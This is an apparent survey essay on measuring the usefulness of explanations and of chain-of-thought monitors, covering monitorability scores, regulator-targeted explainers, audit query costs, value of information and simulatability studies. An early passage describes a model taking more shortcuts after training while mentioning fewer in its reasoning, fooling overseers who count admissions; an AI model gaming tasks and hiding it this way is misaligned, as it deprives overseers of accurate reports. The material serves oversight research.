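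Each type of test covers a different Y, so a model's results on one may not carry over to another. The model that reasoned only about loops and recursion would score perfectly on a process test about program structure but no better than chance on an outcome test about cheating.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the usual score, called g-mean², as sensitivity times specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, however rare cheating is. Flagging half the cases at random scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a more sensible baseline than zero.

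The choice of cases also affects the score. If a planted hint didn't influence the model, its reasoning has no influence to reveal, so *Monitorability as a Free Gift* keeps only cases where the intervention changes the output at least 5% of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also selects problems on which the intervention had an effect, but it uses one batch of responses to select them and a fresh batch to calculate the score. Using the same batch for both would have favoured problems where the effect looked large by chance.

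Even when a hint raises a model's success rate, nobody can say which individual successes it caused. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) handles this with a score from the benchmark MonitorBench. If a model passes a task 40% of the time without a hint and 60% with it, at least a third of the successes with the hint must be due to it. A monitor that attributes a third of them to the hint therefore scores 1, and one that attributes a quarter scores 0.75. But the formula doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would also score 1.

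The same paper compares monitors given only the reasoning, only the model's actions, or everything. OpenAI's researchers likewise compared monitors with and without access to the reasoning. An overseer needs this comparison because a monitor given everything might get its whole score from the actions. If it scores 0.70 with everything and 0.68 with the actions alone, the reasoning added very little for that monitor, even if it was clear and complete.

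Counting how often a model admits to misconduct is a poor substitute for any of these tests. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30 of every 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them in its reasoning. After further training, it takes shortcuts in 38 and mentions only 8. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a large improvement, although the model now takes more of them. Everything the model wrote could still be accurate despite the omissions. To find out whether a model is taking fewer shortcuts, someone has to look for them in the work itself.

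### What a regulator should ask to see

Regulators face a similar choice when they can see only a summary of a company's model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) shows that the summary that loses the least information is generally the wrong one to request if the regulator has a particular kind of misconduct in mind.

In their analysis, a lender builds a complex model f that predicts repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator wants a somewhat different model, f_P, perhaps because it also cares about gaps between ethnic groups. It can't examine all of f, but it can see an explanation, which consists of the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables, S. The regulator sets the values that these coefficients must have. The lender complies and does as it likes with everything that the explanation leaves out. The resulting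 model is

x_S · β + r(x),

where the regulator controls β and the lender controls r.

The regulator's main decision is therefore which variables to put in S. An agnostic explainer uses those that best summarise the model, which means choosing S and β to minimise

E[(f(x) − x_S · β)²].

A targeted explainer uses those that best summarise the disagreement between lender and regulator, by minimising

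E[(f(x) − f_P(x) − x_S · β)²].

If the regulator is concerned about a gap in average scores between groups, the best variables for the second choice are the ones that best predict which group an applicant belongs to, even if they predict repayment poorly.

In one of the paper's hiring examples, a manager's algorithm scores applicants by whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their work history. The company worries that the scores disadvantage women, who in this example have more gaps. Half of the applicants have a degree and 30% have a gap, and the two features are independent and have equally large effects on the score. Degrees account for more of the variation in scores because their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the variance of gaps is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the company can see the effect of only one feature, the agnostic explainer will report the effect of degrees.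 That report is accurate and is the best one-variable summary of the algorithm, but the manager can still penalise gaps as heavily as he likes. A targeted explainer would report the effect of gaps.

The regulator could avoid the problem by allowing only models simple enough to inspect in full, but these usually predict less well. In the paper's analysis, the regulator does better by allowing complex models with a good explanation whenever its disagreement with the lender is easier to summarise than its ideal model.

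The overseer could also ignore the model and punish bad results. Blattner and colleagues argue in an early draft that this is usually a mistake, because high default rates might come from reckless lending or from an unexpected recession, so honest lenders would protect themselves by turning away every risky applicant. The draft also considers how many numbers a targeted explainer has to report. If the lender wants to distort only one coefficient, one well-chosen number is enough to stop it. If the lender could misbehave in more ways than the explainer has numbers, the explainer will fail to prevent some misconduct.

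### Results from consumer lending

The researchers tried this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the lender's model on 518 variables, which did not include ethnicity, and tested it on a fifth of the files. They inferred ethnicity from names and addresses to measure gaps between groups. Both explainers used five variables, and the lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

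The table shows how many percentage points higher the approval rate and the average predicted probability of repayment were for non-minority applicants than for minority applicants. It also shows the model's mean squared prediction error.

| Lender's model | Approval gap | Gap in average prediction | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
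| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

Both explainers beat the simple model on every measure. If the regulator rather than the lender chose the simple model, the approval gap would be 1.0 points, but the prediction error would rise to 0.114.

The targeted explainer did best on both gaps, though most of the improvement came from having any explainer. The agnostic one cut the approval gap by 3.7 points, and targeting removed the remaining 0.9. The difference was even smaller in a second test, where the regulator cared about how well the model predicted defaults in a bad economy. The researchers assumed that a group of recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times and all repay in good times. The prediction error in bad times was 0.178 with no constraint and 0.156 with either explainer. The targeted explainer's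 error was lower than the agnostic one's only in the fourth decimal place.

These results are much less dramatic than the hiring example, partly because the two explainers shared several variables. Some of the variables that best predict repayment are also related to ethnicity, so a regulator who constrains them for one reason also affects the other. A general-purpose explanation is useless only if the overseer's concern is unrelated to what drives most of the model's outputs. But an overseer who sees only that explanation can't tell whether the two are related.

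To target an explainer, the regulator has to know what kind of misconduct to look for. An explainer built to reveal ethnic disparities could easily fail to show that a lender takes too much risk. Also, the lending figures measure what the regulator achieves by dictating coefficients, which an auditor who can only approve or reject a model can't do directly.

### Which explanations shorten an audit

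If the overseer can state its question precisely, it can also compare explanations by how many queries they save. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) does this for the question of whether a model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that changing this feature alone would change the decision for some inputs. For example, an auditor might suspect that a lender's model uses home postcode as a proxy for race. The auditor can't see the model but can send the lender made-up applications. For each one, the lender truthfully returns the decision and an explanation of an agreed type.

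Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode until a pair gets different decisions. If postcode changes the decision for 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. This works for any kind of model.

With the right explanation, one query can be enough to show whether a lender's model uses a postcode index. Suppose the auditor knows that the model is linear, meaning that it adds up the features with fixed weights and approves scores above a threshold. The lender's explanation is the nearest counterfactual, which is the closest input that gets a different decision. The shortest way to reach the threshold is to change each feature in proportion to its weight. If income has twice the weight of the postcode index, the nearest counterfactual changes income twice as much as the index. If the index has no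 weight, it stays the same, because changing it would add distance without affecting the score, so the auditor only has to check whether the index changed.

An anchor is a rule that covers a region of inputs with the same decision, and it can be true without reducing the number of queries an auditor needs. If a linear model has a threshold of zero and adds no constant to the score, doubling or halving all the features never changes the decision. An anchor that covers only such multiples of the original application is perfectly accurate, but the auditor could have worked it out from the decision alone. Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors were much better than this worst case and considerably reduced the number of queries on standard datasets.

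They also studied decision trees, where the explanation is the path of tests that led to each decision. The auditor checks whether postcode is on the path. If it isn't, the auditor changes one of the features on the path to reach another branch and checks again. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, though in the experiments the average was considerably lower than the number of nodes.

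The single-query result depends on getting the nearest counterfactual, which the language models that Mayne and colleagues tested rarely found. It also depends on the auditor knowing that the model is linear. Günther and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about what makes explanations informative.

Even a reliable answer about sensitivity may not settle the loan auditor's question. A good model could also be sensitive to postcode, unless it has regional costs as a separate input, which the test would hold fixed. The auditor would have used a single query to learn only that location mattered.

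## How much an explanation is worth to a decision

Learning that location mattered is useful to the loan auditor only if it can change the decision to release a model or send it back. The value of information measures this. It is how much better the best decision does, on average, with a signal than without it, and calculating it takes four ingredients:

- the actions a that the overseer can choose from;
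- the states s that the overseer is unsure about, such as "bad model" and "good model";
- the probability of each state;
- the utility u(a, s), which is how good action a turns out to be in state s.

Without a signal, the overseer has to take the same action in every case, so the best expected result is

R(none) = max over a of E[u(a, s)].

With a signal Z, the overseer can choose a different action for each report z, so the best expected result is

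R(Z) = E_z[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | z] ],

and the value of Z is R(Z) − R(none). For an overseer who reasons perfectly this is never negative, because ignoring the signal is always an option.

Suppose the auditor loses 10 by releasing a bad model, loses 2 by sending back a good one, and loses nothing by deciding correctly. If p is the chance that a model is bad, releasing it has an expected loss of 10p and sending it back has an expected loss of 2(1 − p). The auditor should send a model back only if p is above about 16.7%. Before any explanation, p is 10%, so the auditor should release every model, at an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per model.

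V, the statement that location mattered, removes 0.055 bits of uncertainty but is worth nothing here, because the auditor releases the model whether V is true or false. Even if V is true, p rises only from 10% to 14%, which is still below one in six. P, the statement that postcode raised refusals with income and regional costs held fixed, identifies every bad model and cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0. Finding out whether P holds is therefore worth up to 1 per model to the auditor.

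V would be worth something if bad models did more harm. For comparison, let Q be the statement that the model refuses everyone from at least one postcode, and suppose Q is true of half the bad models and none of the good ones.

| Loss from releasing a bad model | Expected loss with no signal | Value of V (0.055 bits) | Value of Q (0.186 bits) | Value of P (0.469 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
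| 20 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |

At a loss of 40, the auditor should send back any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being bad. When Q is false, that chance is still 5.3%, so the auditor sends back every model and knowing Q makes no difference. V is now worth more than Q, even though it carries less than a third as many bits, because the auditor can safely release the 30 models in 100 for which V is false.

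An explanation's value also depends on what else the auditor knows. The quick postcode test flagged all 10 bad models and 9 of the 90 good ones. At the original losses, an auditor who sends back every flagged model has an expected loss of 0.18. If V is false for a third of those 9 good models, as it is for good models in general, the auditor can release 3 of them and the loss falls to 0.12. V is therefore worth 0.06 to an auditor who has already run the quick test, although an evaluator who tested V alone would have found it worthless and discarded it.

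### True explanations that do harm

The value of information is an average over everything the overseer might learn. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, instead score a single explanation in the actual situation. They define its goodness as the listener's expected reward after hearing it minus the expected reward without it. This difference can be zero or negative.

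In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. "Because the roof was thatched" helps him decide whether to replace his own roof. If both contributed to the fire, "because of the drought" would be just as true, but with that answer he could still wonder whether thatch is dangerous.

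An explanation can improve results on average and still do harm in most of the cases where someone gives it. If releasing a bad model means a loss of 15, the auditor should send back any model with more than an 11.8% chance of being bad, which now includes every model for which V is true. There are 70 of these in every 100 models. Sending back the 10 bad ones avoids a loss of 15 each, while sending back the 60 good ones means a loss of 2 each. V therefore improves the expected result by 0.3 per model, but by Harding and colleagues' measure it is harmful for 60 of the 70 models it is true of, so judging V by the outcome of a single audit would usually give the wrong answer.

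### When one explanation is better for every decision

An evaluator often doesn't know what the receiver will have to decide, or how harmful each mistake would be. Harding and colleagues suggest a game as a general-purpose substitute for the real decision. The receiver picks one factor to change and scores a point if changing it would change the outcome. Receivers who do well know what the outcome depends on, which is useful for many purposes.

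A stricter approach is to ask whether one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a statistician who runs the first can achieve any expected losses that the second would allow. He took this definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

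Nobody could check this for every decision separately, but we can check whether one signal is a garbling of another, meaning that someone who sees only the second could imitate the first by adding noise or leaving things out. An auditor who knows whether P holds can imitate V by writing "location mattered" whenever P is true and, when P is false, writing the same for a random two thirds of the models. The imitation has the same statistical relationship as V to whether a model is bad. So in any decision that depends only on whether the model is bad, an auditor with P can do at least as well as one with V. The same is true for Q, which the auditor can imitate by tossing a coin whenever P is true.

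Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, note that the converse is much harder to prove: if a signal is at least as good as another for every decision, the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell proved this for two possible states in 1951 and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

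For many pairs of signals, neither is better for every decision. Neither V nor Q is a garbling of the other, so the better choice depends on the losses, as the table showed. The comparison also depends on which states matter to the decision. For the decision about the lender's address records, the relevant states include whether a good model uses location, which V reveals and P doesn't. The auditor can then no longer use P to imitate V, and neither P nor V is better for every decision.

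### More bits and worse decisions

A garbled signal never carries more bits than the original, but a signal with more bits isn't always better for a decision. An example from Rauh and colleagues works well as a choice between two repairs, where an engineer has time for only one. A model may have fault A, fault B or no fault. The right repair gains 1 if there is a fault, and neither repair gains anything if there isn't. Two tools each report either "A" or "B".

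| State | Probability | Useful repair | Detailed tool reports "B" | Blurred tool reports "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3/8 | neither | never | 1/3 of the time |
| Fault A | 3/8 | A | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| Fault B | 1/4 | B | always | always |

The detailed tool gives 0.66 bits of information about the state, and the blurred one gives 0.31. But the engineer's best expected gain is 3/8 with the detailed tool and 1/2 with the blurred one. An engineer with no tool could also expect to gain 3/8 by always choosing repair A, so the detailed tool doesn't improve the expected gain at all.

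Much of the detailed tool's information is about whether the model has a fault at all, which doesn't affect the choice of repair. It also reports fault A as fault B two thirds of the time. The blurred tool can't distinguish fault A from no fault, so it splits the same number of mistakes evenly between them, and the half made on models with no fault do no harm. The blurring has to happen before the tool produces its report, because garbling a finished report never improves it.

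### Three values of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a procedure for evaluating explanations based on the value of information. In its main setting, a person uses a model's prediction to make a decision about a case, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. Let X be the features of the case, Ŷ the model's prediction, Z the explanation and H the decisions that people make without the explanation. The procedure estimates three quantities.

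| Value | Formula | What a low figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(none) | Even perfect use of the features would hardly improve the decision |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(H) | People's decisions already reflect nearly all the useful information |
| Behavioral | B(with Z) − B(without Z) | People do no better with the explanation |

B is the average utility people achieve, which researchers measure by giving the explanation to some participants at random. R(H) is the average utility an ideal reasoner could achieve by seeing only people's decisions. Someone who answered every yes-or-no question wrongly would have a perfect R(H), because the reasoner could reverse each answer. R(H) therefore measures how much information people's decisions contain, even if people don't use all of it well.

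The theoretic and human-complementary values are the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because researchers can find out whether a task leaves any room for improvement before they test an explanation on it. To compare explanations, they split the theoretic value into two parts:

R(X) − R(none) = [R(Z) − R(none)] + [R(X) − R(Z)].

The part in the first brackets is what an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone, and the rest would have to come from the features. Similarly, R(H, Z) − R(H) is what the explanation alone could add to people's own decisions.

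*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) had already proposed scoring explanations by how accurately a software agent can do the user's task with them. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation's usefulness depends on more than what it conveys by itself. For example, a note that the model is right only 60% of the time would be the same for every patient, so a doctor couldn't diagnose anyone from it, but it might persuade her to rely more on her own examination.

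The behavioral value can be negative. At the original losses of 10 and 2, an auditor who overreacts to V by sending back every model for which it is true raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.2, so V is worth −0.2 to this auditor, compared with 0 to an ideal one. The behavioral value can also exceed the theoretic value if people start out doing worse than someone who knows only the overall probabilities. Guo and colleagues treat that as a sign of a badly designed task, because the researchers could have helped people just by giving them those probabilities.

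If the losses are uncertain, the procedure compares signals at every threshold where a decision-maker might switch actions, such as the auditor's one in six. When the state has only two possible values, a signal that does at least as well as another at every threshold is at least as good for every decision.

### Why an ideal reasoner would not need the explanation

Guo and colleagues also prove that R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ), which means that someone who reasons perfectly and has the features and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. The argument has three premises:

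1. The explanation is a function of the features and the prediction.
2. The reasoner already has the features and the prediction.
3. Processing what the reasoner already has can't add information.

An ideal reasoner can ignore the explanation Z if given it, and compute Z if not. The signals with and without Z are therefore garblings of each other, meaning that each can be produced from the other without further information, so by Blackwell's theorem they are equally good for every decision. The same argument shows that the prediction is worthless to an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people an explanation is assuming that those people aren't perfectly rational.

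That assumption is safe, but processing can still make information usable, as decrypting a message does. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner who could benefit. One sees only a noisy version of the features, as a tired radiologist reading an X-ray might, and the explanation makes the useful pattern easier to find. The other has accurate beliefs but chooses carelessly, and the explanation helps them judge when to accept the model's prediction. However, someone who doesn't know how the features or the predictions relate to the outcome couldn't use highlighted words or feature scores. They would need direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

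If explanations help only by compensating for imperfect reasoning, researchers can't work out from theory alone how much a particular explanation will help. They have to test it with the people or programs that will use it.

Overseers often lack the inputs that the reasoner is assumed to have. A regulator who reviews refusal notices may never see the applicants' files, and so learns something new from a notice that cites a late payment. But the regulator would learn at least as much about the applicant from the file, so the benefit comes more from disclosing the inputs than from explaining the decision.

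For an auditor, the weakest premise is that the explanation is a function of the features and the prediction. LIME and SHAP scores also depend on how the model treats other cases. The premise still holds if everyone knows which model produced the prediction, because the features then determine the scores. But an auditor doesn't know which model it was, and two loan models can give an applicant the same score for different reasons. The explanation therefore also depends on the model, M, and the auditor can't compute it from X and Ŷ. This means the explanation can be valuable even to an ideal reasoner. P is worth 1 to a perfectly rational auditor who has every application and every decision, provided that those applications don't already reveal how the model uses postcode.

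So the proof applies to a doctor who uses a known model to decide about a patient, but not to an auditor who has to decide about the model. If the auditor gets the weights, M is known, and an explanation again helps only an imperfect reasoner.

In Blattner and colleagues' main analysis, the regulator knows as much as the lender about who repays loans, but still benefits from an explanation of the lender's model. The analysis also shows that the value of information is a limited measure, because it treats the probability of each state as fixed, while their lender chooses a model after learning what the regulator will check. If routine audits for P led lenders to reduce the share of bad models from 10% to 1%, the value of checking P would fall from 1 to 0.1 per model, even though the audits would be preventing more harm than before.

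### Patients and product reviews

Guo and colleagues illustrate the medical case with hospital records and chest X-rays. The state is whether a patient has heart dysfunction, which they infer from blood tests. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and skipping it has a utility of 0.5.

A data set like this can easily make an ideal reasoner look too good. Every X-ray is different, so a reasoner that had memorised the outcome for each image would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore grouped similar cases, and their estimates depend on the grouping. They chose one that worked about as well on cases they had set aside as on the rest.

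The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of what one could achieve without looking at the patients, so a good explanation could have helped. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP, and two similar patients, one with the same prediction and one with a different prediction. The similar patients were worth more by themselves than the LIME or SHAP scores, but all four explanations were worth far less than 0.12. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the "human" decisions contained almost none of the useful information. The researchers generated those decisions by applying rules to radiologists' reports, so the result demonstrates the method but isn't evidence about doctors.

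They also reanalysed two experiments in which people judged texts with help from a model. In one, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they had to say whether book or beer reviews were positive. The table gives the behavioral value in percentage points of accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Explanation | Behavioral value |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | 10 (7 to 13) |
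| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | 7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

The human-complementary values help explain the difference. Without explanations, people's decisions about the hotel reviews contained only about a fifth of the useful information. The highlights and similar reviews could by themselves supply 26% to 39% of what was missing. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations by themselves added practically nothing to people's decisions, with one exception among the book reviews. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the poor results if applied before the experiment. They recommend collecting some decisions made without explanations, then choosing the explanations that would add the most to them.

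That advice is sensible, though the prediction was made after the results were known and rests on two experiments. The highlights for the hotel reviews were also reconstructed, because the original data didn't include the ones participants saw.

The behavioral value can be misleading. The random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points even though they contained no information about the model, so people can do better with an explanation without learning anything from its content. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that better performance doesn't prove faithfulness also applies here. The real highlights did only 3 points better than the random ones, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

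### An audit for toxic training data

The third demonstration is closer to an overseer's job. Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor had to decide whether that model was the toxic one, and the utility was the auditor's accuracy.

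The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, used in place of a person. It received the text and the continuation, either on their own or with descriptions of the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder. Qwen3-14B had also written those descriptions.

For an ideal reasoner, the explanations became more valuable up to three features and then levelled off. At that point they supplied about 96% of the theoretic value by themselves. The simulated auditor gained much less:

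| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The last two features added almost nothing for an ideal reasoner, but the auditor still did slightly better with them. Guo and colleagues infer that the auditor wasn't using all the information it had, and suggest training as a remedy. A researcher who saw only the gain of 0.04 might have blamed the features and looked for better ones.

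The theoretic value, R(X), is supposed to be the most anyone could achieve with only the text. The researchers assigned texts to models at random, so even an ideal reasoner could do no better than guess from the text. The estimate is higher than chance because the method groups texts that already share an explanation and an output. This grouping is harmless when the features determine the explanation, but in this audit the explanation also depends on the unknown model. The estimate is therefore better understood as the joint value of the text, the continuation and the explanation.

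A gain of 0.04 applies to a verdict on a single text, and a real auditor could examine many texts from the same model. If the features raised accuracy from 50% to 54% for both models, and mistakes on different texts were independent, a majority vote over 401 texts would be right about 95% of the time. The experiment didn't test this, and mistakes by one language model may well be related. It also covered only two small models with a crude difference between them, and a human auditor might use the features better or worse than Qwen3-14B did.

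### Explaining what people don't already know

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, design explanations around R(H, Z) − R(H), the most that a signal Z could add to people's own decisions, H. This complementary information value is low if Z has little to do with the outcome or if the decisions already reflect what Z contains. They also calculate this value for single cases and divide it among the model's features with the Shapley method. Unlike ordinary SHAP scores, the resulting scores measure how much each feature contributed to what the prediction adds to people's own judgement.

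The researchers tested these new scores in a preregistered experiment with 421 people, who estimated the prices of 12 houses and then revised their estimates after seeing a model's. Participants saw six features of each house, but two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were rescaled and labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six features, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. Both models had average errors of about 14%. But an ideal reasoner who already had people's estimates could have cut the error by a further 4.6 percentage points with the six-feature model and by only 2.0 points with the four-feature model.

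This advantage was barely visible in what people did. Averaged over all the explanations, seeing the model's prediction reduced people's errors by 6.2 points with the six-feature model and 6.0 with the four-feature one. (These reductions exceed the ideal reasoner's because they start from people's raw estimates, whereas the reasoner has already corrected those estimates for any consistent bias.)

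The explanation made more difference. With the six-feature model, errors fell by 6.0 points without any explanation, by 5.9 with SHAP scores, and by 6.9 when the display also highlighted the features that contributed most to the complementary value. SHAP scores alone didn't help, although they described the same predictions. With the four-feature model, SHAP scores with highlights reduced errors by only 5.3 points. The experiment disguised features to create a gap in people's knowledge, so the highlights may help less where features aren't disguised.

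The same paper measured how much useful information people get from a model when spotting deepfake videos, a task without this design. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, people's own decisions about 15%, and their decisions after seeing the predictions about 30%. People also relied less than the model did on whether a face in the video flickered, so an explanation that pointed out flickering could have added more than one about something they had already noticed.

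## Whether an explanation helps predict the model

An evaluator who doesn't know which decision an explanation is for can still test it, by having an observer predict the model's outputs with and without it:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Simulatability is how well an observer, who may be a person or another model, can predict a model's outputs in this kind of test.

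An explanation can be true without improving an observer's predictions of the model. "The output was computed from the input" wouldn't help anyone predict what a loan model will do with the next applicant, and a printout of the weights would hardly help a person either. Predictions also don't improve when the observer could already predict the model, so the test can detect explanations that tell observers what they already know.

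### Forward and counterfactual tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, its output and an explanation, and works out what would have to change to get a different output.

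Some early forward tests were too easy, because people had to predict the same outputs that the explanations were about. A LIME explanation, for example, often comes with the model's predicted probability, so people could simply read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, added four controls:

- people saw explanations for some inputs and made predictions for others;
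- they first made the same predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations;
- the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so people couldn't do well by giving the true answer;
- they had to predict every output, so a tool couldn't score well by covering only a few inputs.

Hase and Bansal also made the counterfactual test easier to run. People saw an edited input and predicted the model's output for it, with or without an explanation of the original output.

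Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The explanations were LIME scores, anchors, similar known cases (prototypes), step-by-step edits that changed the output, and a combination of all four.

Without explanations, people predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20), and prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points (1 to 18). The other 18 comparisons showed no clear improvement. With 20 comparisons, chance could easily produce one positive result, but the intervals are so wide that the study could also have missed real gains.

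One of the failures involved a review that called a film "bittersweet", which the model classified as positive. The anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" instead, so the anchor, however accurate, didn't apply to it. The model classified the edited review as negative. Across all the tools, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

People also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons, but the ratings didn't reliably indicate which explanations helped people predict the model. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with anything from a 3-point lower to a 5-point higher chance of a correct prediction.

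### Faithful heatmaps that don't help

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised this design because people always made predictions without explanations first, so they might have improved through practice. Their experiments had 1,150 online participants, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation or none. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and the model's classifications of them, then predicted how it would classify seven new images. Some saw explanatory heatmaps while studying, and a control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, but nobody saw heatmaps while predicting.

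Their measure, Utility, is accuracy with the heatmaps divided by accuracy without them, combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means the heatmaps did not help.

| Task | Accuracy without heatmaps, by round | Utility of unrelated heatmaps | Utility of six real kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 56%, 66%, 63% | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves of two plant families | 70%, 77%, 79% | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
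| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59%, 62%, 59% | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

The husky model had learned to look at the background instead of the animal. The best heatmaps, from a tool called Grad-CAM, raised people's accuracy at predicting the model in the last round from 63% to 84%. For each of the first two tasks, three kinds of heatmap gave a statistically significant benefit. No kind gave a significant benefit on the fox task, where the model misclassified half of the images.

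Colin and colleagues also scored each tool's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it rated most important and measuring the fall in the model's score, which is the same idea as comprehensiveness. Faithfulness was only weakly related to Utility, and the relation may even have been negative. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful tools were among the most faithful. The comparison covers only six tools and one measure of faithfulness, but it doesn't support the idea that more faithful tools are more useful.

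Their best explanation for the fox result is that a heatmap shows which parts of the image the model used but not what it detected there. If the heatmap highlights the ears, a person still doesn't know whether the model responded to a pointed shape or a round one. The highlighted parts of the two species looked very similar, so the heatmaps were too coarse, just as "location mattered" was.

### Explanations that contain the answer

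Explanations in words often give away the output they explain. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimate that this is true of about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another. Discarding them would leave very little to test. Instead, the researchers separate explanations that leak the output from those that don't, calculate the gain within each group, and average the two:

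LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others).

An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the output from it without seeing the input.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 are misleading and lower it by 10. The ordinary gain is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 26 points, but the LAS is only 10, because the two groups count equally.

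The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On common-sense questions, a language model acting as the observer predicted 92% of outputs with one system's explanations and 90% with human-written ones. Yet the system's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the human-written ones scored 14.7. Crowdworkers' ratings were also a poor guide, since they were more closely related to whether an explanation leaked than to whether it helped. The vacuous rationales in the REV tests showed that LAS doesn't completely solve the problem.

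### Precision and generality

Asking about a different input makes leakage less of a problem, because an explanation of one answer doesn't usually contain the answer to another question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe a case where GPT-4 said a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

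In their test, language models write new questions related to each explanation, and people judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. They drop the questions that it doesn't settle, then calculate two scores from the rest:

- precision = the share of settled questions that the model answers as the explanation implies;
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of settled questions.

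An explanation with high precision and low generality is accurate but covers a narrow range of cases. Suppose a model refuses a loan, and the explanation is that it refuses tenants on one particular street who earn under $40,000 and have exactly two defaults. Even if this is always true, it only answers questions about nearly identical applicants. If those questions have an average similarity of 0.9, the generality is 0.1. The explanation "The model refuses anyone with two defaults" would answer much more varied questions.

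On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation with generality (no higher than 0.05), so an evaluator needs both scores. It also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations.

These measures don't include a comparison with an observer who hasn't seen the explanation. If the observer would have predicted 80% of the answers without it, a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped. The measures also give no precision score, rather than a low one, to an explanation like "it used the applicant's data", because an observer can't use it to predict any answers.

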